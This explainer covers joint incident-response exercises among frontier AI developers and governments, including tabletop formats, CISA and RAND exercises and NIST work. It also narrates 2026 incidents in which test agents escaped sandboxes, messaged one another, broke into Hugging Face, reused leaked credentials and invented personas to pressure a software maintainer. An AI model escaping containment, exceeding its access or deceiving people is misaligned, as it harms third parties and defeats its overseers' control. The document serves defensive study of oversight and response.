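# Voluntary joint incident-response exercises among frontier AI developers and governments

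## What is a joint incident-response exercise?

A joint incident-response exercise is a rehearsal in which several organisations work through an invented emergency together. Power companies, banks and emergency services routinely hold such exercises. The participants are the people who would handle a real emergency, such as engineers, security staff, lawyers, press officers and on-call officials. They receive reports of a problem, decide how to respond and pass warnings and requests to one another, while observers record where the work stalls.

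Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time, have reasons both to want joint exercises and to avoid them. They compete for customers, staff and computing power. Yet they rely on many of the same cloud providers and the same open-source software, and their AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line) can reach strangers' computers. A serious incident at one developer may therefore involve its rivals, a bystander and several governments within a day. Can these parties rehearse together when no law requires it, and how would they do so?

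### What the players do

Emergency planners in the United States classify exercises by what the players do, and people who work on AI incidents have borrowed their terms. The standard reference is the federal manual *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020). Its main division is between exercises in which people talk and those in which they act.

In a workshop, participants write something together, such as a mutual-aid agreement or a standard procedure, without simulating an emergency. For example, a few developers and a government agency might agree on a single form for reporting a runaway agent and a list of whom to call at night.

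In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an imagined event and gives the players a series of problems, and they talk through what they would do without touching a live system. The manual tells organisers to remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment", since people who fear blame tend to recite the official plan. A tabletop can be short. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, the non-profit investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, includes a sixty-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

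In a functional exercise, the players do their jobs in real time and under pressure. They send the notifications, open the crisis call and revoke the passwords, usually in a copy of the real system, though the movement of people and equipment is normally simulated. Controllers work from a timed script. A "simulation cell" plays every organisation that is not taking part, and evaluators compare what the players do with what their own plans require.

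A full-scale exercise adds the real movement of resources across many organisations at once. In a flood exercise, ambulances drive. The equivalent for an AI developer might be to halt a large training run or cut a data centre off from the internet, and it is hard to imagine many firms agreeing to that for practice. FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, puts the general point simply: the more an exercise tests, the more time its planning and training take. Firms that have never rehearsed together would sensibly start with a tabletop. (The manual also lists the drill, which tests one function, typically inside one organisation.)

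Controllers move an exercise along with injects, which are pieces of invented news that they give to players to force a decision. In a scenario about an agent that has escaped its test environment, an inject might be a message from a cloud provider to the developer's duty officer at 02:40 on a Sunday. It says that one of the developer's agents is logged in to another customer's account, and that the provider will cut the connection in fifteen minutes unless the officer objects. Cutting the connection would stop the agent, but it would also end the live record of the agent's activity, which investigators may need. If the officer asks for more time, the other customer's data remain exposed. The players may also discover that nobody in the room has the authority to answer.

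Right after play ends, the players hold a short meeting, called a "hotwash", to discuss what went well and what did not. The organisers then write an after-action report on what the exercise showed. An accompanying improvement plan lists each corrective action, who is responsible for it and when it is due. For example, if the exercise showed that the night-time contact number had changed, the plan would name someone to update it and set a deadline.

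### Who the main bodies are

Most of the leading American developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety and security. Its members signed an agreement in 2025 to share some kinds of safety information.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the country's networks and essential services. In 2024, its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which plans with industry, led CISA's first AI tabletop exercise. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes the four-hour event.

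The US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models has had three names in as many years. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

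Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the UK government. UK AISI has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing," "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably, but a joint exercise mainly rehearses incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes them in four ways.

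| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways at once | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
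| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

A developer that notices a new trick for getting models past their safeguards and describes it to its competitors is engaged in information sharing. If a criminal later uses the trick to extract customers' records, the developer sends a formal notice to the authority named in law, which is incident reporting. Incident response is the work its engineers do meanwhile to block the criminal's accounts, work out which records were taken and warn the customers.

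Participants in a joint exercise rehearse their response to an incident. Reporting is one of several tasks. Participants have to write the notice while the simulated incident is still under way, and they can find out whether they know where to send it. Information sharing happens mostly before and after the exercise. Earlier exchanges provide realistic scenarios, and the after-action report gives participants something new to share.

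The Forum also warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond, and the timescales support this. Under a 2022 US law, operators of critical infrastructure will generally have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the final rule was still under White House review in November, so for now most private companies that report to CISA do so by choice. Even a report that met the 72-hour deadline could arrive two days after the agent in the example above had finished with the stranger's account. A report also doesn't require a reply, whereas during a response the sender needs to find out quickly whether the recipient has cut the connection and kept the logs.

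Near-misses are events that did not become incidents but easily could have. The Forum believes that many of them will fall below any sensible threshold for formal reports and that voluntary sharing suits them better. They also make good material for exercises, because planners only need to continue the events until they become an incident.

### Three kinds of AI incident

The word "incident" covers events that call for quite different responders. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes two categories: incidents in which somebody attacks an AI system (the AI as object) and incidents in which the use or failure of an AI system causes harm (the AI as subject). The second category includes both deliberate misuse and malfunction. It helps to separate these when planning an exercise, giving three kinds of incident: attacks on an AI system,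 misuse of a model by a person, and an agent acting outside its limits.

An exercise might simulate an attack on the AI system, in which thieves slip malicious code into a software package that a developer's servers install automatically. Over a weekend, they copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is close to ordinary data theft, and the developer's security team, its cloud provider and the police would recognise most of the steps.

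In a scenario about misuse by people, a criminal gang opens forty accounts with three developers and uses their models to write extortion messages tailored to each hospital it targets. The models work as designed. Each developer sees only a fraction of the gang's activity, none of it very alarming, and the pattern appears only when the three compare what they have seen.

*An agent acting outside its limits.* A developer asks an agent to speed up a database inside a sealed test environment. Without being told to, the agent finds a badly configured gateway to the internet, then a password someone left in public code, and starts running its jobs on a university's computers.

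US agencies now have a term for the third kind. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten key practices for developers that train or test such agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), they define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A plainer name is "AI control incident". The definition is narrower than Raunak and Cihon's "malfunction", which also includes a chatbot that makes things up or encourages a user's delusions. Those failures can do serious harm but seldom require an urgent response from several organisations.

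The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, a technique known as prompt injection, the agencies count its actions as instructed and do not class the event as primarily a control incident. This distinction is reasonable for working out causes afterwards but less helpful during the incident. The university sees the same strange logins whether the agent looked for the password by itself or followed a hidden command, and the developer may need days of reading logs to find out which happened. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, lists the exclusion among the document's blind spots for companies that could become victims. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such worries, but the objection seems right as far as it goes.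 An exercise could reproduce this uncertainty by withholding the cause and testing whether the players can act together without it.

### Why a private drill is not enough

Any developer can and should rehearse by itself. The October practices recommend drills, and much of the guidance on exercises assumes a single organisation. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for NIST, covers only events within one organisation.

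A private drill cannot test the hand-off, when a task or a piece of information passes from one organisation to another. In the case of the university's computers, the developer has to reach the university, the cloud provider and CISA, and probably wants to reach UK AISI too if the university is British. It should also warn any rival whose agents run in the same test software, because the gateway may be open there as well. In a private drill, colleagues with a script play all of these parties. The drill shows whether the staff remember to call, but the colleague who plays the university always answers and believes the caller. A real help desk might take a message from an AI company about a runaway agent for a hoax. A government agency might have nobody on duty who can read the logs, or the rival's lawyers might forbid its engineers to reply. Two governments might make conflicting demands,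 with one wanting the agent stopped at once and the other wanting the evidence kept intact.

Hand-offs of this sort seem common, judging by the TechRadar article, which counts about thirty accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. By its count, about half reached an outside party. Participants in NIST's May workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

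A developer could test some of this with less effort by calling its cloud provider one afternoon and going through the steps together. That may well be enough for a hand-off between two parties, but it does not help with conflicting demands from several sides, or with making repairs while others keep asking for updates. CISA's national exercise in March 2022 was designed to have players respond and communicate at the same time. Over four days, players from government and industry dealt with attacks on their own organisations while practising sharing information and coordinating with outsiders, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2022).

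### What "voluntary" means

A company may decline a voluntary exercise, or leave halfway, without breaking a rule. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the regulatory power to order a developer to attend. Each company also chooses how fully to take part. US exercise planners use an "extent of play agreement", in which each organisation puts this choice in writing. One developer might send its incident team with full authority to make decisions, while another might send only a lawyer and a policy adviser. Acting on the findings is also voluntary, unless the participants have agreed otherwise.

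Participants' legal duties remain in force during an exercise. If they discover a real break-in, the usual reporting laws apply to it.

An invitation from a government also carries more weight than one from a trade body. According to Transformer's article, the US administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models in 2026, and a company in Anthropic's position may hesitate to decline a one-day exercise with the same government. Voluntary guidance can also come to matter in court. Frances Green, the lawyer who wrote the National Law Review article, expects the October practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and a company that had never held a drill would then have to explain why.

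## What have AI developers and governments rehearsed so far?

American AI companies and government agencies have rehearsed AI incidents together at least twice, in two 2024 exercises on cyber incidents involving AI systems. In 2025, officials and analysts rehearsed a crisis started by runaway AI agents, but no AI company took part. The companies also rehearse disasters privately. There seems to be no public record of rival developers and a government rehearsing an incident caused by the developers' own agents.

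### CISA's two tabletops

JCDC ran the first exercise on 13 June 2024, a four-hour session at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, attended by more than 50 specialists from companies and agencies. CISA named thirteen of the companies in its press release. Three belong to the Frontier Model Forum: OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which took part through its cloud business. Five are security firms (Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Robust Intelligence and Cranium). The rest were IBM, Cisco, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and two data companies, Scale AI and Palantir. OpenAI was the only named company whose main business is training frontier models. CISA did not name the Forum's other members, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but said that other technology firms took part. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* put the total at 15 companies, so if both counts are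 right, at least one of those three was absent.

The U.S. government participants were the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Departments of Defense and Justice, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

Clayton Romans, then JCDC's associate director, told CyberScoop that the work was partly meant to establish a common vocabulary, because some of the AI firms were new to the collaborative and others had worked with it for years. CISA had four objectives for the exercises: to explore what information firms and agencies could share in a cyber incident involving an AI system, to see how companies respond when such an incident unfolds in several stages, to find weak points in industry and government plans, and to learn what the federal, industry and international participants needed from one another.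 Three of the four objectives mention information sharing, so the exercises were closer to a discussion of who should tell whom than to a rehearsal of containment and repair.

CISA did not disclose the storyline at the time, which is normal for a tabletop exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. The agency later published the three-module storyline through its web page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

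The scenario opens with a poisoned spam filter. A spam filter learns from examples which messages are junk, and an attacker can poison it by slipping misleading examples into its training data. Harmful mail then gets through while the filter appears to work normally. Staff who notice the bad mail may conclude that the filter isn't very good, so the players first have to decide whether they are looking at an incident at all. CISA wanted the companies to discuss this question. CyberScoop reported that the exercise was partly about what counts as an AI-related cybersecurity incident, and Romans pointed out that the threat might be to the AI system itself or to another system that an AI had created.

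The next module involves a false model release. More people now need to know, because the incident affects anyone who downloads the model or believes the announcement. The company has to tell customers which releases are genuine, and it may need other firms to help stop the false one from spreading. A company that treated the spam filter incident as a minor internal problem must now decide whether the two events are connected.

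The government players joined in the last module, and the organisers told them nothing about the earlier ones. What the officials knew therefore depended on what the companies chose to pass on and how well they explained it. The companies had to decide how much to disclose, to which agency, and whether to include suspicions they could not yet prove, while the officials had to work out what to ask. This is a realistic starting position while reporting to CISA remains mostly voluntary. It also bears directly on CISA's objectives, because players who already knew the facts would learn little about sharing them.

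Because everyone was in the same building, no company had to find the right official's number or persuade a duty desk that its call was genuine. The exercise could therefore show what companies tell the government once they are talking to it, but not whether they could reach it. Time was also short. If the 50 participants had shared the four hours equally, each would have had less than five minutes to speak, even before subtracting the opening and closing remarks by CISA's director and an FBI official.

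CISA has not said publicly how well the players did. In September 2025, its exercise page included the first scenario but no after-action report. The remaining evidence is what participants told reporters. Romans said the exercise had helped CISA and the companies work out whom to contact on each side when an AI incident happens. Kyle Wilhoit, a threat researcher at Palo Alto Networks, valued the chance to discuss current threats and guess at new ones. Both had reason to speak well of the event, but Romans's claim is modest and plausible, and a list of the right contacts is useful as long as someone keeps it current.

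Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco later in 2024. This time the participants included critical infrastructure companies that were building AI into their operations. They tested a draft playbook for handling AI security incidents together. CISA's staff had drafted it to answer questions raised in the first exercise, so trying it with a different mix of participants was a sensible next step. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises, according to a later CISA press release, so the second probably had around a hundred. CISA has published less about the second exercise than about the first. The scenario was not on the exercise page in September 2025, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether the draft failed anywhere or what CISA changed as a result.

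### The playbook

CISA promised an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" by the end of 2024 and published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. The short version, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), includes a checklist of what a company might tell the agency about an incident or a weakness in its systems. Everything in it is voluntary, and CISA welcomes information even from companies that cannot complete every item.

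The checklist has nine headings. Some items would suit any hacking case, such as how and when the company detected the attack, which internet addresses it came from, and how confident the company is that somebody meant harm. Others are specific to AI, such as the model's name, version, design and source, what the company knows about the model's training data, and whether an agent or an assistant from another firm was in use. CISA also asks for a list of outside systems the model may have been able to reach directly. If the attacker used a prompt to make the model misbehave, CISA asks for the prompt and the model's answer.

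In such a report, the company with the poisoned spam filter could name the filter, describe the training data, state that it suspected poisoning but had not confirmed it, estimate how many users had received the harmful mail, and attach a few of the messages. It would mark the report under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels for how widely recipients may share information. CISA's analysts would then sort and check the information, combine it with other reports and decide what to do. They might warn other victims, publish advice or help to disrupt the attacker's servers.

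Under the playbook, a company reports to CISA or to the JCDC group, and CISA decides what to share further. That suits a threat that builds up over days. But when an AI agent is moving through someone else's network, the developer needs to reach that network's owner directly, and the playbook offers little help with that.

CISA also excluded "AI safety topics", which it described as risks to human life, health, property or the environment, from the playbook's scope and told companies to handle these through their own procedures. A developer whose agent had got into a university's computers would find parts of the checklist useful, especially the line about systems within the model's reach. But the checklist also has a section on the malicious actor, with questions about the attacker's identity and methods, and in this case there may be no attacker. The university could reasonably call the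 event a break-in, which would bring it back within cybersecurity. National Law Review makes the same point about the new federal term "SI control incident", which can overlap with an ordinary cyber incident when an agent compromises another party's system. Two participants in an exercise might easily disagree about whether the playbook applied.

A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects companies that report through JCDC, but only when they share technical signs of a threat or measures against it. The law covers AI-related information only if it falls into one of those groups.

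Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised regular updates when the playbook was published, and CISA described it as a living document, but no updated edition seems to have appeared. In September 2025, eight months after publication, the exercise page still carried the statement that CISA "will incorporate" the lessons of the exercises into a playbook. The clearest sign of later use is a set of slides by a NIST computer scientist, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The slides use a working definition shared with the CISA playbook for incidents in which an AI system is the victim or target, so the definition is still in use, at least for attacks on AI. It is harder to tell whether companies have filled in the checklist during real incidents, since reports to JCDC are usually confidential and a well-handled case might never become public.

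### Officials without the developers

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran a series of games on the case CISA had left aside, in which an agent causes trouble by itself. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", over two months beginning in spring 2025. The scenario is part of RAND's "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND's researchers expect the United States to make much of its policy on such systems in reaction to crises, because nobody can foresee their effects well enough to legislate in advance. They therefore wanted to learn what decision-makers would wish they had prepared.

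Each game takes two hours and has ten to sixteen players, who need no preparation. RAND kept the format simple so that it could repeat the game with different groups. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who meet to advise the US president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, an expert briefs the players on events, and the players discuss what to recommend. Notetakers record the information players ask for and the plans or tools they find missing.

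In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way around the world. The government does not know who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents caused the attack without anyone controlling them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

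In the first turn, players mainly discussed who was behind the attack. Those who suspected China regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. Those who suspected terrorists preferred a broad coalition that China might join. If an AI agent had escaped human control, players wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before it spread further. A government can hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess in the first hours could be very damaging. Several players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, and suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that the attack might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

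The players then found that the government's knowledge of AI was limited. They wanted to capture and analyse copies of the agents, find out who owned or had built them, and establish whether the attack was an accident. Many noted that most people with these skills work for private companies. Some thought the government should build its own team, while others preferred an arrangement for calling on the AI labs at short notice, but the groups did not settle on what form that arrangement would take. Players in all four runs also wanted to switch off infected machines, but the government would need help from the companies that make and operate them, some of which are abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks as well, so officials might have no trustworthy way to call anyone.

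The players also had no plan to follow for identifying, tracking and shutting down infected systems. They wanted one, and said that the United States had neither thought it through nor built the means to carry it out. Players in every run wanted diplomatic channels prepared in advance, including a back channel to China about runaway agents. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought that citizens might help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that they would wreck equipment the authorities needed. The groups agreed only that messages needed to be ready.

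Who was in the room matters for reading these results. Smith and colleagues give the make-up of each group, and the totals here are sums of their figures:

| Run | Top officials, current or former | Other officials, current or former | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
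| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND, universities and think tanks. Everyone in the fourth run was a current or former official, while the third run had one. The government players came from a useful range of departments, including State, Treasury and Commerce, and some had held very senior posts. But RAND does not list any AI company as playing itself. When the group needed to know what a developer could do, it could only add the question to a list.

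The RAND game had no developer who could report an escaped agent, which probably made attribution look harder than it would be in some real cases. If a frontier developer's own agent had escaped, the developer might recognise its traces within hours by comparing its logs with the addresses involved in the attack. A call to officials could then settle whether China was responsible. In other cases a call would not settle the question, for example if the agent ran on a model that anyone can download, or if the developer had not noticed the escape. A company that did recognise its agent would also have strong reasons to consult its lawyers before calling. The RAND players could not explore any of these possibilities. In CISA's first exercise, the companies held the information and officials had to get it from them, but the incident was an attack by outsiders, which is much less embarrassing to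 report than the escape of a company's own agent.

The findings are also opinions that people formed in two hours. Players said they wanted faster analysis, a plan and a back channel, which any group in that position would probably want. The game could not show whether any of these would have changed the outcome. RAND's researchers seem aware of this problem, and proposed later runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly or receive draft plans to criticise, to give a better idea of which preparations make a difference. The scenario is also extreme because the team chose to emphasise loss of control. Officials several ranks below the Principals Committee would probably handle a much smaller incident, such as an agent using a university's computers without permission.

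### A workshop and a promise of exercises

NIST brought together a much wider group on 14 May 2026, when more than 400 people joined its workshop on AI incident management. Speakers on NIST's published agenda included the head of the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, a crisis-response specialist from Google, the director of the Frontier Model Forum and an incident-response executive from the security firm CrowdStrike. A researcher from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, sat on a panel about who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved.

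The attendees included many of the people a joint exercise would need, but the day consisted of presentations, the panel and an hour of breakout discussions. Half of the breakout groups discussed attacks on AI systems, and the other half discussed misuse and malfunction. NIST plans to divide its own work the same way, and according to its slides, the second part will focus on harm to national security and public safety.

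The closest thing to a rehearsal on offer was the set of short role-plays that In-Q-Tel presented. One role-play (In-Q-Tel, 2026) begins when a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting faked videos is biased. The scenario suits a single organisation, but it does not require participants to contact a competitor.

NIST's report on the workshop came out later in the year, and ExecutiveGov summarises the difficulties participants described. Ordinary security monitoring may miss what an agent is doing, because it covers networks and user accounts, and an agent with valid credentials can look like a normal user. Cutting off one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, so responders have to find and revoke its permissions. It can also be hard to establish what happened, because the same agent may behave differently when investigators run it again under similar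 conditions. Other organisations, such as model providers, cloud companies or resellers, often hold the records investigators need, and their contracts may not oblige them to hand these over.

Players in a joint exercise could run into each of these difficulties and learn from it. They might revoke an agent's password and then learn from an inject that the agent had already created a second one on another company's service. Or the cloud provider might decline to release its logs without a request from the right customer. Workshop participants discussed tabletops on agent failures, among many other proposals, and the workshop report includes the idea. NIST has committed to little, however. It plans a "community of interest" on incident management, which could use workshops and tabletops to find gaps, according to MeriTalk. It also plans a group within the NIST AI Consortium, Task Group 8,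 for organisations that develop or test highly capable agents on long tasks.

Task Group 8 seems a more promising host for a first exercise than the community of interest, because its members would be the organisations whose agents might escape. The community of interest is open to a wider public, and companies would probably be reluctant to discuss their weak points in front of several hundred people. So far, though, NIST has described the task group's purpose as discussing challenges and strategies.

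### Outside the United States

The public record is thinner for other countries. The four foreign agencies at the Reston exercise attended as observers, so they had no decisions to make. This was a reasonable way to begin, but in a real attack on an AI company with British customers, the British agency would have to make its own decisions. When CISA later described the two exercises together, it included international partners among the participants but did not say which countries had taken an active part in the second.

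Japan's AI Safety Institute has written guidance on responding to AI incidents, and its chief researcher, Kazuaki Nimura, spoke at the NIST workshop. There seems to be no public record of the Japanese institute, UK AISI, the European Union or Singapore holding an incident exercise with frontier developers. Some may have done so in private. CISA published its first scenario only later, and an agency worried about helping attackers has good reason to publish nothing. But other governments and companies couldn't learn from an exercise kept private between one government and one company.

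The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, reported a similar impression from its 2025 Athens Roundtable on serious AI incidents. Its list of insights from the discussion included that "response capacity exists on paper only" and that people detect incidents too late. These are the views of attendees, not the results of a survey of governments, but the remark about response capacity fits what is publicly known.

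### What companies plan by themselves

Companies run their own exercises but say little about them. On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe (full text in Ya Libnan, *AI companies plot "the day after"*, 2026). The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027.

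The planning Axios described has more to do with politics than with engineering. The planners assumed that Democrats would be stronger after the midterm elections and would move quickly to restrict AI, and that many members of Congress would understand little about the technology, so much of the effort went into educating legislators. Executives saw no chance of new regulation at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that Washington would turn to after a disaster. Axios writes largely for people who follow politics, so its reporters may have heard more about Congress than about companies' security teams. Even so, a plan for the hearings that follow an incident will not help a duty officer decide whether to cut off an AI agent.

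OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, none of which it treats as inevitable. Its spokesperson did not say whether outsiders take part or whether the exercises lead to changes. Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI's exercises resemble CISA's tabletop or are closer to public-relations planning.

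Handling the events under discussion would require several parties. According to NDTV, the scenarios include a swarm of agents escaping from a company's internal test environment and a criminal finding a new way to misuse models that are already available. Axios reported a recent example of the second. According to CrowdStrike, a hacker allegedly used AI tools from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it. Neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic alone would have seen the whole crime. In an internal exercise, Anthropic's staff could practise spotting the request about selling data, but they would have nobody at DeepSeek or the banks to ask where the data came from.

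## What did the incidents of 2026 show about joint response?

In July 2026, AI developers, a government institute and several outside companies had to respond to real incidents without, as far as outsiders can tell, ever having practised together. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Agents that UK AISI was testing tried to deceive people who maintain open-source software. Four developers also learned that their models had entered other people's systems during tests built by one contractor, Irregular, an Israeli start-up that measures how well AI models can hack.

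The parties had no agreed joint procedure, so the dates give a fair idea of how well they coordinate without one.

| Case | Agents acted against outsiders | Developer or tester found out | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic, in Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's tests | Not given | 29 July | 4 August |
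| Meta, in Irregular's tests | Not given | Late July, according to Irregular | First week of August |
| Google, in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | 18 September |

### Two halves of one investigation

The OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test. OpenAI had tried to cut the test off from the internet and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see how much they could do. From 8 July, agents found ways to get online, and between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, looking for anything that would help them pass.

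OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of the company's teams saw agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials, and the next day they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders in charge of incident response had grasped what the messages between agents meant.

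The decision of 27 June looks worse now than it could have at the time. A hacking test sets off security alarms by design, so someone on call at a weekend has little evidence to tell whether a model is doing its task or has strayed from it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in by itself. Its security team uses a language model to sort alarms, and several of them together gave the intruders away, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company told the public on 16 July, and by the time OpenAI understood its own part, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had touched its data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts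 this contact on the 16th.)

On 19 July another alarm went off, this time about agents inside OpenAI's research systems. While investigating it the next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had saved on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its own inquiry had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. The two companies learned that they had been investigating the same incident four days after Hugging Face's public notice and nine days after the agents first got into its systems.

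The contact on 17 July would make a good exercise scenario. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, and apparently neither side asked whether it was the source. Hugging Face might not have been able to answer that question that day, because it may not have found the server name yet. But Hugging Face had announced that autonomous agents were behind the attack, and few organisations run agents on that scale, so it could have asked each large developer to search its logs for a handful of addresses. There seems to be no standing channel for such requests, and a company that received one would probably want its lawyers to read it first.

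The delay also harmed OpenAI. Agents in a later run got back into its research systems using material earlier agents had left behind, which seems to have set off the alarm on the 19th. Containment then took more than a week. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, had reports by 23 July that every job using that family of research models had stopped, and on 29 July shut down another version it had missed.

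Some early information was also wrong. Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July and three days later corrected its description of the outside parties involved, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Anyone who had acted on the first version, for example by cutting off a supplier, would have needed to hear about the correction.

### A government's own incident

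UK AISI contained its incident much faster. On 25 July it began a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network, and it left them internet access so they could download tools. On the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving in an unusual way. Staff were reading the agent's records within minutes, and in about an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

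The hour of containment followed up to three days of activity. At least one outsider seems to have noticed something before AISI did. The volunteer refused the code, and someone publicly challenged the agent while it was still running. Neither could have known that the accounts belonged to a British government test. They would most naturally have complained to GitHub, which hosts the project, but GitHub would have seen only some suspicious new accounts.

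AISI told GitHub before it published, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and warn the users the agents had approached. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI told the company on 3 August, six days after the discovery and one day before both organisations went public. AISI had 122 long records to read and may have wanted to be sure which model had done what. Still, for six days OpenAI could not check whether the same model was doing similar things elsewhere. OpenAI also had a particular reason to want to know, because in one run its model had used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, which neither lab could have discovered from its own records.

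On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its own hacking tests because it suspected that its models had got online, and by the 24th it had found three cases in which they had entered real organisations' systems. AISI started its test on Saturday the 25th, with internet access on and an Anthropic model among the seven. Neither organisation's announcement mentions a warning from Anthropic to AISI in those days. A warning might not have changed AISI's plans, since it had given its agents internet access on purpose. But anyone else testing an Anthropic model would want to hear about such cases, even at a weekend and before the facts were complete.

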